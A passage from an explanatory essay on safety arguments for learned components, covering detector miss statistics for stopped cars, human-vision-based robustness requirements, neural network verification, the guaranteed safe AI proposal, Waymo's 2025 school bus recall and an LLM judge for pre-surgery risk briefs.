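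Salay and colleagues concede that, although independence is appropriate for typical cars, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They also note that the cause matters, because rain may disturb each frame separately, while a badly reflecting surface stays the same from one frame to the next. They suggest separate calculations for typical and unusual cars, which would require knowing how common the unusual ones are. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector always missed, the pattern rate would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. A sample of 1,546 frames would contain only one or two frames of such cars.

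Persistent misses are probably the main danger, because the tracker usually keeps a car's track through scattered ones. If misses were independent, nine in a row would occur in only about one ordinary approach in a billion. Nearly all the sequences in the published bound for ordinary scenes are therefore harmless. The tracker can't help when the detector has never detected the stopped car, because there is no track to keep. In that case, by the example's braking figures, an approaching car that holds 40 km/h uses up its safety margin in 12 frames, two fewer than the supposed minimum.

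Several studies have found persistent misses. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a distant car in the KITTI recordings that disappeared for three frames, probably because of its distance and black paint. A tracker that treated misses as independent, with a rate of 5 per cent, would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9 to 11 per cent. One that allowed for persistence would lower it only to 87.5 per cent. With the paper's strongest detector, though, allowing for persistence raised the overall tracking score only from 86.4 to 86.6, so such misses may be uncommon once the tracker accounts for objects that block the view.

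*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which the BEVFusion detector missed a real car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. Independent misses at anything like the KITTI rate would practically never produce such a long run. A single case does not show how often such runs occur, but it is enough to rule out independence as a general assumption.

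Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the stopped-car example with a camera detector. They entered the miss rate per frame, 0.23, as the pattern rate without converting it, and obtained a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about one crash every two kilometres. Assuming independence would not have helped, because at that miss rate about 40 per cent of approaches would contain 14 or more scattered misses. They would have needed a narrower pattern or a measured value of c.

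A car might also monitor its detector for misses. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor on the internal activity of a lidar detector that missed at least one road user ahead in 15 per cent of test frames. Using several frames instead of one improved the monitor slightly. But to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it had to raise an alarm in 76 per cent of the frames without one, which is far too many for a car that brakes at each alarm.

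### Counting the errors that matter

Engineers can make the stopped-car argument without defining a car, because the people who label the frames decide what counts as one. The engineers specify only which errors are dangerous, using speeds, distances and braking rates that they can state exactly. "Fewer than 14 misses during the approach" is a partial specification that developers can trace to a particular crash.

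Salay and colleagues call the resulting measurements *risk-aware metrics*. In their example, a miss counts only if the vehicle is directly ahead, so missing a parked car on the far side of the street carries no penalty. Ordinary benchmarks count both errors equally. Hoss and colleagues describe an earlier alternative that compares the path a planning program would choose from the detector's output with the path it would choose from the labels. Ranking the entries in a nuScenes competition this way would have changed their order significantly.

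Recent metrics mostly score each error by its likely consequences. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard a car would have to brake to avoid an object that the detector missed, and how much speed it would lose by reacting to an object that isn't there. For the car that went undetected for 16 seconds, the required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s², which is more than the gentle rate in the stopped-car example. In another recording, a phantom object lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They chose these thresholds themselves, and they recommend the metrics for finding failures worth studying, not as a replacement for tests of the whole driving system.

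Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, focus on position errors. Placing a lorry two metres too far away is more dangerous than placing it two metres too close, although the usual accuracy scores may be the same. Their metric gives full marks for position only if the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the real one. They report that a combined score based on this metric correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate in simulation, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, the standard accuracy score. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) also treats overestimated distances as unsafe.

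A high correlation helps a developer choose between detectors, but it doesn't show how often a car using the chosen one will crash. *EPSM* (2025), which scores the detection of objects and lanes together, explicitly warns that the metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Salay and colleagues obtain a crash rate, but only by making assumptions about the tracker, the brakes and the dependence between frames. If a developer changes the tracker so that it drops objects after five misses, the figure of 14 no longer applies, even though the detector is the same.

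### Labels, samples and unlisted hazards

The method still needs labelled ground truth and a rule for what counts as a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues accept a detection whose centre is within three metres of the real object's centre, but a three-metre error is most of the gap for a car that plans to stop four metres short. Salay and colleagues exclude such errors by assuming that a detected car's position is correct. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) adds that testers must decide whether to count a single missed frame, since it may be irrelevant to the driving task.

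The samples must also resemble the roads where the car will drive. The KITTI frames show a small city in summer, by day and in clear weather, and they include moving cars as well as stopped ones. Salay and colleagues assume that a car's motion makes no difference to the detector in a single frame, but a broken-down van with its doors open might be harder to recognise than a car in a queue. Each further condition, such as fog or darkness, needs its own labelled sample, and a small sample loosens the bound, as it did for the 67 crowded frames.

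The list of hazards must be complete, or someone must justify a value for the residual r. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government catalogue of crash types that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 per cent could be a basis for r. But the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, who do not fail in the way Uber's software did in Tempe. The worked example leaves r blank, so it gives no upper limit on crashes from all misperceptions, no matter how small the figure for stopped cars is.

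## Requirements taken from human eyesight

The limit of 14 misses in the stopped-car example is precise, but it holds only for a car with that speed, those brakes and that tracker. Engineers can also write precise requirements for the detector itself, without defining "pedestrian", by stating how its outputs for related images must be consistent with each other.

### Rules that avoid the definition

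Salay and Czarnecki list several kinds of rule that could go into a partial specification. Besides the height limit, they suggest limits on position, since a human figure inside a shop window may be a mannequin. Such rules are subject to the grounding problem, because a program must find the figure and the window in the pixels before it can apply them.

An *invariance* avoids this difficulty. It is a change to the input that must leave the output as it was:

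F(g(x)) = F(x) for every image x

Here F is the detector and g is the change, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right. A tester needs only the two images and the two answers, and doesn't have to know whether either image contains a pedestrian. The more general *equivariance* requires a particular change in the output. If the picture moves ten pixels to the right, for example, the box around a pedestrian should move ten pixels too. Engineers can use such rules to check training data, to penalise violations during training, to test the finished model, and to catch faulty outputs on the road. (Testers of LLM judges use the same idea when they reword an answer and see whether the score changes.)

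A detector can satisfy every invariance and still be wrong, for example by answering "no pedestrian" to every image, so engineers still need labelled tests. Invariances also need a limit on the size of the change. If a one-pixel shift must never change the answer, a detector that reports a pedestrian must still report one after repeated shifts have moved the pedestrian out of the picture. Similarly, a little fog shouldn't change the answer, but in thick enough fog nobody could see the pedestrian. One way to set this limit is to measure what people can still see.

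### How much frost people can see through

Hu, Salay and colleagues took this approach in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They used a checklist of computer vision hazards to help choose eight distortions: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

The settings of a distortion are a poor measure of its effect, because brightening a dark photograph can help the viewer while brightening a pale one hides things. Hu and colleagues therefore used a score for *visual change*. It is 0 if people can't see the difference or if the picture has improved, and otherwise

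visual change = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality. It equals 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the picture degrades.

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants looked at original and distorted photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Each distortion had 1,000 pairs of original and distorted images, and five people judged every image, for 80,000 answers in all. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A second experiment tested four of the distortions on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry pictures.

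They sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs this was 0.84. The point at which people's answers to the distorted image stopped matching the answers to the original was 0.91. These two numbers turn the slogan in the title into requirements that a program can check:

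- For frost with a visual change of up to 0.84, the model must recognise cars at least as accurately as it does in the original photographs.
- For frost with a visual change of up to 0.91, the model must keep its answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

Testing the second requirement takes no labels at all, so a developer could use ordinary unlabelled recordings.

The limits vary widely. People's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.98 for blur but only 0.48 for one of the colour changes, so the score is only a rough guide to how hard a car is to recognise. The limit for frost was 0.61 on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. Hu and colleagues found that the ImageNet limits stayed stable across random subsets of the photographs, but a developer with a different camera or task would have to repeat the experiment with people.

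### What the tests found

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The CIFAR-10 models did fall short, losing between 0.8 and 8 percentage points of accuracy within the human range. The ImageNet models lost at most about half a point, and whether they meet the requirements depends heavily on the size of the test.

Random noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, by an estimated 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A classifier passes only if its estimated drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 could have passed only by being a full point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clear ones, which was impossible because it already scored 99.5 per cent on the clear ones.

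The people had an easier test than the model does. Their range ended only where the drop in their accuracy was large enough to detect, so smaller drops counted as tolerance, whereas a model has to show that its accuracy does not drop at all. A new group of people might well fail the requirements derived from the first group.

The comparison with standard benchmarks is more convincing. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the usual tests for distorted images, apply each distortion at five fixed strengths, which often don't match what people can tolerate. For JPEG compression, CIFAR-10-C stops well short of the human limit. The model RLAT scored 99.1 per cent on that part of the benchmark, the highest of seven models. When Hu and colleagues tested it over the whole human range, its accuracy fell from 99.3 to 94.4 per cent and it dropped to fifth place.

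They also highlight RLATAugMixNoJSD, which came second for JPEG compression on the benchmark and second on accuracy within the human range, but last at keeping its answers, supposedly changing 6.35 per cent of them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others. In a yes-or-no task, an answer changes only if the model is wrong about exactly one of the two images. This model was wrong about 0.6 per cent of the originals and 3.4 per cent of the distorted images, so it could have changed at most about 4 per cent of its answers. RLAT's figure of 2.3 per cent seems too low, because its accuracy fell by nearly five points. The two figures would fit much better the other way round, so someone may have swapped them.

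The larger limitation for a safety case is that both requirements compare a model with itself. A detector that misses wheelchair users in clear photographs can also miss them in frost without violating either requirement. SMIRK's guard rejected the construction worker in perfect simulated daylight, and adding frost or blur would not have revealed why.

### What a proof about a network covers

Distortion tests use a sample of images, whereas *neural network verification* programs try to cover every image within a stated range. Typically, the program starts from one labelled picture, lets every colour value change by up to 1/255 (one step on the usual digital scale), and tries to prove that the network's label stays the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so it can have more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ such variants, too many to test one by one.

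The program starts from the range of each input and calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each artificial neuron, layer by layer. If the score for "car" must be between 2.1 and 2.6, and every other score must be below 1.9, the label can't change and the proof is finished. If the ranges overlap, the program divides the problem into smaller cases with tighter bounds. It also searches for a counterexample, a permitted variant that changes the label.

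The field holds a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 programs competed on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

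The 94 per cent success rate partly reflects the choice of problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the problems used it. The two vision transformers, small versions of a common modern design, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The object detector was a cut-down model that took images 52 pixels square as input.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks that a developer had trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

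| Images and permitted change per colour value | Correct on the original | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Requiring stability against larger changes lowers accuracy a lot. Even a change of 8/255 is only about 3 per cent of the brightness scale, which is tiny compared with the effect of frost that people can see through.

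None of these proofs shows that a label is right. The correct label comes from the person who labelled the test image. If a network mistakes a pushchair for a shopping trolley, a program may be able to prove that the network will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Each proof also covers only images close to one test image, and almost all future camera images will fall outside that range.

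Verification can establish more when a network's inputs have a meaning. One set of problems uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify acceptable advice for a range of situations. Another set gets closer to this for camera images by placing an image generator in front of the network. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The network then estimates the distance from the picture. A program can try to prove that the estimate is close to the true value for every picture the generator can draw within a given range. This specification is precise, but it applies to generated pictures, so somebody has to show that real streets look like them.

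### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar three-part arrangement for AI systems in general. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

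One proposal for a self-driving car is a rulebook that ranks the rules of safe and lawful driving. The world model would cover the car's other parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other people. Monitors would check during the drive that the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a backup system would take over under a smaller set of rules.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a car takes ten steps a second and its model is wrong with probability at most one in a million at each step. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of safety over that hour is 96.5 per cent. Most of the model's errors would presumably be harmless, but somebody would have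 to measure how many.

One objection is that "never hit a pedestrian" still requires a definition of "pedestrian", now inside the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for "harm", which they call vague. They add that a measurable substitute may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable system optimises for it. They offer several replies.

One answer is to specify the whole system. Engineers can define a safe car even if they can't define a correct detection, since "the car never touches a person" is precise in a model where people are objects with known positions. This is probably their best answer, but the proof then needs an assumption about how camera images relate to those positions, such as how often the detector misses a person and for how long. Engineers can only get those figures from labelled recordings, and persistent misses would cause the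 same problem there as in the stopped-car calculation.

Another suggestion is to write the specification in logic and let a neural network decide what counts as a pedestrian. The proof would then cover only the people the network recognises as pedestrians. Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the car could still have killed her even with a proof that it would never hit anything the software classified as one.

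A conservative specification avoids this by requiring more than safety needs. Salay and Czarnecki, for example, replaced "pedestrian" with "obstacle", but a car that meets that requirement will also brake for plastic bags. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair point against rival proposals, but it does little to defend their own, whose main attraction is the guarantee.

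### The critics and the cost of proof

Other critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, the data on starting conditions would be too poor for strong guarantees. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be true without being exact. It might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that limit would still be valid.

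The usefulness of such a model depends on how loose its limits are. It might assume only that a pedestrian can run in any direction at up to 5 m/s. A car braking from 36 km/h at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian could be anywhere within ten metres, so the car could hardly pass anyone on a pavement at that speed. Assuming a lower maximum running speed would make the car more practical, but some pedestrians would exceed it. In the discussion below Ammann's article, a sceptic who had been offered co-authorship of the original proposal called the claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible "risible".

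Steve Omohundro, another co-author, conceded in the same discussion that direct verification of large transformers is unlikely to be practical. He prefers a *gatekeeper*, a simple program between the AI and the world. The AI must prove that each proposed action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. His example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Max Tegmark, also a co-author, describes a network that learned to add numbers in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team automatically turned the network into ordinary code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Both examples work because an approved list and the rules of addition are complete specifications.

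Proofs used to take so much work that this alone was a strong objection to relying on them. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work, and AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. This makes gatekeepers more practical and should allow engineers to verify larger networks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is among the best-known criticisms of the proposal, also welcomes using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

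In mathematics, however, somebody has usually stated the theorem before the search for a proof begins, whereas a pedestrian detector has no formal statement of what it must detect. AI can help here too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, it might find that one definition counts a wheelchair user as a pedestrian and another counts them as a vehicle. People would then have to decide which definition the car should follow.

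## Waymo's school bus recall: faults found after release

The traffic rule for school buses is much easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped while the bus shows these signals. But a driverless car can only obey the rule if it recognises the bus and its signals, which depends on learned components. In 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The violations continued after Waymo changed the software and filed a recall.

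### From the first reports to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report of the incident, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district then reviewed footage from cameras on its own buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had reported nothing, but the cameras had recorded violations since the first week of classes in August.

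Waymo was already investigating, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it filed with NHTSA. On 22 September, its monitoring recorded a car, possibly the Atlanta one, that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on too early. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found a cause and wrote a fix. A safety committee approved the fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

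Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo cars in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during bus hours, about eight hours a day. A district official told School Transportation News that Waymo "disagreed" (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

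Those five violations show that Waymo's letter was premature, but not that the fix failed. The last of the 19 was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, three days before Waymo finished installing the software. Stronger evidence that the fix failed came on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

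Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it on 10 December, for 3,067 cars. Recalls like this are called voluntary, but the head of NHTSA's defects office had asked about one a week earlier (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall formally covered the fix that the cars had already received in November, so it put no new software on the road.

### Prediction, planning and recognition

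According to the recall report, the fault was in prediction and planning. Waymo designs its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. The fix stopped the software from ranking getting out of the way above waiting for the bus.

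Under ISO 21448, the ranking was an insufficiency of specification, and engineers could correct it without retraining anything. The prediction method may be a learned component, but this isn't clear from Waymo's report.

This fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all from 25 September onwards, but the district had found 19 violations going back to August, before most cars had the faulty release. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May, according to Education Week (2026).

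One later case clearly involved recognition. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The question concerned the part of the traffic rule that nobody can write as a program. The November fix could hardly have prevented this, because it only made the car keep waiting for a bus whose signals it had recognised.

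Neither agency has published the causes of the other violations that occurred after the fix, so the public does not know whether they came from recognition, prediction, planning or remote assistance.

### The investigations in late 2026

By mid-January, Austin's count of violations had risen from 19 to 24. If the extra five all came after the fix, the rate may not have changed. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, and holidays left only about five school weeks in the two months after the fix. At that rate, we would expect about eight violations in those weeks, and chance alone would produce five or fewer roughly one time in five.

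Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported another violation on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Philip Koopman, the main contributor to UL 4600, predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report would take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but it may still have had some effect, because the period after it was longer and the fleet had roughly doubled its weekly mileage. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as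 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is correct, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every school bus has a camera. At the earlier rate, Waymo's cars would have committed about 30 violations in about 20 school weeks. The absence of any suggests that the rate has fallen by at least 90 per cent, unless Waymo has changed where or when its cars drive.

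### Waymo's safety case and crash record

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the company builds a safety case. Waymo considers hazards in three layers: the system's architecture, how the car drives, and the running of the service. Before a release, the safety case supports a prediction that the remaining risk will be acceptable. Once the cars are in service, Waymo compares the prediction with what happens on the road. The paper doesn't include the safety case for any particular release, so it doesn't show whether anyone had tested the August software around school buses.

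Waymo also publishes crash statistics. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the number of crashes avoided for each outcome (45, 306 and 707), which makes it possible to estimate the counts behind the percentages:

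| Outcome | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Rough 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 3 | 48 | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 67 | 373 | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 155 | 862 | 79–85% |

The intervals here account for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. Even so, the reductions are too large to be luck. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, because 220 million miles, even with no deaths, is less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires to show a death rate as low as that of human drivers.

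*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues that covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent than with human drivers, and injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent.

The measured safety advantage of Waymo's cars seems to depend little on which human drivers they are compared with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. The advantage can vary more with the outcome measured. At 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 80 per cent for crashes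 with any reported injury but 55 per cent for crashes reported to the police. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

### How an average hides a rare failure

These figures are compatible with repeated failures around school buses. According to Waymo, no school bus violation had led to a collision by January 2026, so those violations had not added to the crash rate.

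The effect would have been small even if children had been hurt. Suppose that the cars passed 100 stopped buses in those 220 million miles, and that one pass in 100 injured someone. (Both numbers are invented.) This would add one crash to the 155, and the reduction in injury crashes would be

1 − (155 + 1) / 862 = 81.9%

instead of 82.0 per cent. If one pass in ten had injured someone, it would be 80.9 per cent. If every single pass had injured a child, Waymo could still have reported 70 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

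Judging how well the cars handle school buses requires knowing the share of encounters in which they fail. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) therefore asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, has said its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. This is plausible, since human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo. Austin records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.7 per cent of the total for roughly half a school year. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7 per cent of the traffic that met stopped buses, and Waymo would have to publish how often its cars met them to show that.

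Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Peña also cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries when announcing the recall, and said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Koopman is more critical in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He objects that the public had twice been promised a fix, and suspects many more violations where buses have no cameras.

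The crash record is good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries overall. But it does not justify tolerating a known fault that puts children at risk, particularly when every car runs the same software and can repeat the fault.

### Monitoring, and testing the next version

Waymo's monitoring detected the problem, and its engineers had a fix ready within about six weeks of the first event they linked to it. But the bus cameras provided evidence that the cars could not provide. A car that fails to recognise a bus's signals may not record that it has broken the rule, so a safety performance indicator for this rule needs an outside source, such as school bus footage.

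Waymo could also have restricted its service while it looked for the cause. It did this in 2026 after problems around construction zones, keeping its cars off freeways until it had a fix (NHTSA, 2026). That November, it recalled 4,488 cars after some entered closed freeway lanes, and again kept them off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Stopping service during school bus hours would probably have cost more than staying off freeways, and human drivers would have made some of those trips instead. But Waymo could have avoided streets with school bus stops at those times.

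The recall report states that the fix was validated successfully but does not describe the validation. The first installations came only six days after the committee's decision. The rollout could not have provided much evidence, because at Austin's usual rate only two or three violations would be expected in 12 days even without a fix. In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses for four hours in a district car park. Even with one encounter a minute and no failures, such a test would show only that the cars fail in fewer than about one encounter in 80. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News.

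By Waymo's account, the August release introduced the fault by changing the cars' predictions. Before the next release, engineers could replay recorded bus encounters with the old and new software and look for any that only the old version handles correctly. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 representative encounters would show that the update had broken fewer than one in 1,000. They would need a separate set of recordings for each rare situation. Recorded traffic also doesn't react to what the car does, so some tests need a simulator or a closed course.

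The tests should include the behaviour that the fix made less important. A car that now waits for a school bus must still respond sensibly to an ambulance approaching from behind, and it must drive on once the bus folds in its stop arm.

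## An LLM judge checking risk assessments before surgery

The components in the driving cases recognise objects, whereas an LLM judge assesses text, which can leave out a crucial fact. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and two colleagues (2025) work through a case where the text is a risk assessment for a patient about to have a general anaesthetic. Three of them are safety engineers at the University of York, where AMLAS comes from, and the fourth is a clinician in Bradford. They built a demonstration to see what safety argument such a judge could support. They give no error rates, because these would depend on the model.

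### A fact buried in the record

Bleomycin is a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. Anaesthetists routinely give far more oxygen than room air contains, which can cause severe lung damage in a patient who has had bleomycin. Clegg and colleagues describe the mortality in reported cases as high.

The size of the risk is disputed. According to *Anticancer Chemotherapy and it's Anaesthetic Implications (Current Concepts)*, the warning goes back to five patients who died after operations with more than 39 per cent oxygen. A later study found no deaths among 77 patients who had more than 40 per cent. *Anaesthesia after neoadjuvant chemotherapy, immunotherapy or radiotherapy* still advises against high oxygen levels as a precaution. Either way, the anaesthetist needs to know about the drug.

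A clinic normally reviews the patient's record before surgery, and the anaesthetist checks it again on the morning of the operation. Hospitals used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes, but in an electronic record the warning may be one flag among many.

### Five sub-scores and a cap

In the demonstration, LLM agents (language models that each play a role) replace the clinic. A surgeon agent proposes an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the record, writes a risk brief and chooses which specialists to consult. Each specialist agent, such as a cardiologist, then writes its own brief from the same record, with word-for-word extracts as evidence. Finally, an LLM judge compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's and scores their agreement from 0 to 100:

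score = 100 × (0.3 × coverage + 0.3 × critical items + 0.2 × correctness + 0.1 × priority + 0.1 × actionability)

Each sub-score runs from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist's brief also contains. Critical items depend on *quality gates*, which are hard rules such as "delay the operation if potassium is 6.0 or higher". Correctness also includes how specific the statements are. Priority compares the order of the main risks, and actionability compares the recommended steps.

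If the anaesthetist's brief misses one major gate, the critical-items score is capped at 0.4 and the total at 69, and a human must review the case. A total of 90 or more counts as High agreement, 70 to 89 as Medium, 40 to 69 as Low, and below 40 as Very Low.

The cap on the total is essential. Without it, a brief that missed one major gate could score up to 82, and one that missed several could score up to 76, both of which count as Medium.

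An imaginary man needs a bowel operation and had testicular cancer 17 years ago. A scanned letter in his record mentions "BEP", a drug combination in which the B stands for bleomycin. The respiratory agent lists ten other risks, and the anaesthetist's brief contains nine of them. The table shows the points in three situations, with the last three sub-scores kept the same for simplicity.

| | No agent finds bleomycin | Respiratory agent finds it, no gate covers it | Respiratory agent finds it, a gate covers it |
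|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 27 (9 of 10) | 24.5 (9 of 11) | 24.5 (9 of 11) |
| Critical items | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Correctness | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Priority | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Actionability | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 94, High | 91.5, High | 73.5, capped at 69, Low |

In the first situation, the score is High because the agents all overlooked the same letter and therefore agree. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that the error goes undetected if both agents miss an item. The design makes this more likely because the anaesthetist agent chooses the specialists. If it overlooks the chemotherapy, it is less likely to consult an agent that would look for the chemotherapy's effects.

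The second situation is also worrying, because one agent found the danger and the total still fell by only 2.5 points. In practice the priority score would probably fall too, which might reduce the grade to Medium, but only a gate guarantees a review. None of the gates printed in the paper concerns bleomycin.

### The objections

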